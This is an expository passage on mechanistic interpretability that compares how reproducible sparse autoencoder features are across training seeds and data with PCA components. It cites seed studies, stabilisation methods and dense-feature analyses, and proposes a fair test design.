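Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

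A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15. But it is also an angle of about 45 degrees, and few analysts would call a principal component stable if it rotated that far. The share of features above this threshold is therefore not comparable with a cosine between two principal components.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found an average absolute cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions. They chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement over three runs, so 0.80 is close to a best case. Features active about once per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features.

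Much of the gap between these two studies may arise because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion and a larger dictionary. They found that larger dictionaries share fewer features. It is harder to explain why Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. One possible reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE were rarely active, which lowered its average consistency.

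ReLU SAEs were also more stable than TopK SAEs in the largest seed study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the decoder cosine was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. For a ReLU SAE of similar sparsity, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training made the TopK features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

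These unstable features behave somewhat like components with nearly equal eigenvalues. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. However, the unstable features had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, and random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60% by chance, so only agreement between much smaller subspaces is strong evidence that the runs share a subspace.

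In their synthetic experiment, 20 of the 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the learned features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, so each run can learn a different set.

All of these studies keep the data fixed, but in Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the seed controls both the starting weights and the choice of text. The results were robust across two seeds, but any difference between them could have come from the weights or the text.

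*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead. It compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. For one TopK variant, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference. The samples were portions of a single stream, not disjoint sets of documents. Without a second SAE trained on 500 million other tokens, it is also unclear how high the share could go.

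### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE with 4,096 features and k = 40. AbsTopK keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes features used together toward right angles. iSAE-ME also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. In the table of Pythia-160M results, code overlap is the number of active features two runs share divided by the number active in either run.

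| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between dictionaries | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

A code overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Allowing negative coefficients accounts for the whole improvement, and adding the penalty reverses part of it. iSAE-ME has the lowest reconstruction error but is less stable than plain TopK in both columns, although the difference between matched codes, relative to their length, fell from 0.49 to 0.30. On synthetic data with independently drawn features, the same version was almost perfectly stable, with a cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997, so success on synthetic data is weak evidence about real activations.

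### Dense features and the first component

An ordinary SAE's feature coefficients are never negative, so it needs two features pointing in opposite directions to reconstruct something like a principal component's score, which is positive for some tokens and negative for others. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, found such pairs among dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. They also found that dense features align with the directions of greatest variance in the residual stream.

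A follow-up, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), shows that this alignment is limited. It examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. One pair of features pointing in opposite directions consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75. The other dense features lay mostly outside the span of even the top five components. Changing the sparsity or dictionary size neither removed the pair nor produced many more like it.

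PCA and SAEs are both fit to reduce squared reconstruction error, so both are likely to represent a direction that holds much of the variance. This is true even if an outlier dimension controls the first component, so their agreement on that component is not independent evidence that it is meaningful. The Gemma Scope SAEs also share a seed, so it is unclear whether the pair would reappear with a different one.

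Sun, Stolfo and colleagues add that dense features may span the right subspace without matching the directions the model uses. When several features are active together on most tokens, sparsity does little to determine which set of directions the SAE learns. The SAE's directions for these features are therefore ambiguous in nearly the same way as PCA's.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give both methods the same activations, from one layer and one list of tokens, with the same scaling and the same centering, which also affects SAEs. The analyst would split the documents into two halves, run PCA on each, and train perhaps five SAEs on each half, using the same five seeds for both.

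| Comparison | What low agreement would indicate |
|---|---|
| PCA on different halves | Sampling error, often because eigenvalues are close |
| SAEs on the same half with different seeds | Training reaches different solutions |
| SAEs on different halves with the same seed | The choice of documents matters |
| SAEs on different halves with different seeds | Either cause, or both |

The last row gives the total instability of an SAE and is the one to compare with PCA. SAEs that share a seed may be similar partly because they started from the same weights.

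For single directions, the score could be the absolute cosine after one-to-one matching, with a separate chance baseline for each method. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match has an absolute cosine of about 0.07 among 10 components but 0.15 among 16,384 features. It is better to report PCA scores by rank and SAE scores by how often each feature is active, because a single average per method would be hard to interpret. It would mix leading components with the nearly arbitrary tail, and common features with rare ones.

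Comparing subspaces takes more care because a dictionary of 16,384 features normally spans all 768 dimensions, so two full dictionaries would overlap completely even if none of their features matched. The analyst could instead take the leading r directions of a chosen group of features, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and compare the overlap with the chance level of r/768. The same score works for the top r principal components. Repeating the whole comparison with another reasonable choice of centering or scaling would test whether the results depend on the preprocessing.

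None of the SAE studies above ran this test. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest. They used many seeds and scored both features and subspaces, but they compared SAEs only with each other and trained them all on the same data. Unless someone has published the comparison elsewhere, it is still unknown which method is more stable.

Individual PCA directions would probably be more stable than individual SAE directions, at least for the leading components. SAE studies often use hundreds of millions of tokens or more. In the earlier power-law example, with 512-token documents and score correlations of 0.3, even the hundredth components from two halves of a billion-token sample would differ by only about 4 or 5 degrees. However, real eigenvalues may be closer together than in that example, which would make the components less stable.

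### Stability and the model's own units

High scores on this test would not show that either method had found the units the model computes with, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. Stability can still rule out some failures. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though automatically written descriptions of them could still score well.

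Suppose a model uses two directions that are 60 degrees apart, with independent strengths of equal variance. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 times that variance, so PCA gives nearly the same components in every large sample. But neither component is a direction the model uses, because the first lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each, and the second is perpendicular to the first.

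An SAE could recover both directions if each were active on only a few tokens. But if they were always active together in a fixed ratio, a single combined feature would give a sparser code, and every run could learn that feature instead.

Low stability doesn't prove that an SAE's features are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data built from 80 true features. The best-matching learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the dictionaries from different runs averaged only 0.77 with each other. The SAEs had found nearly all the true directions, but their extra features differed between runs.
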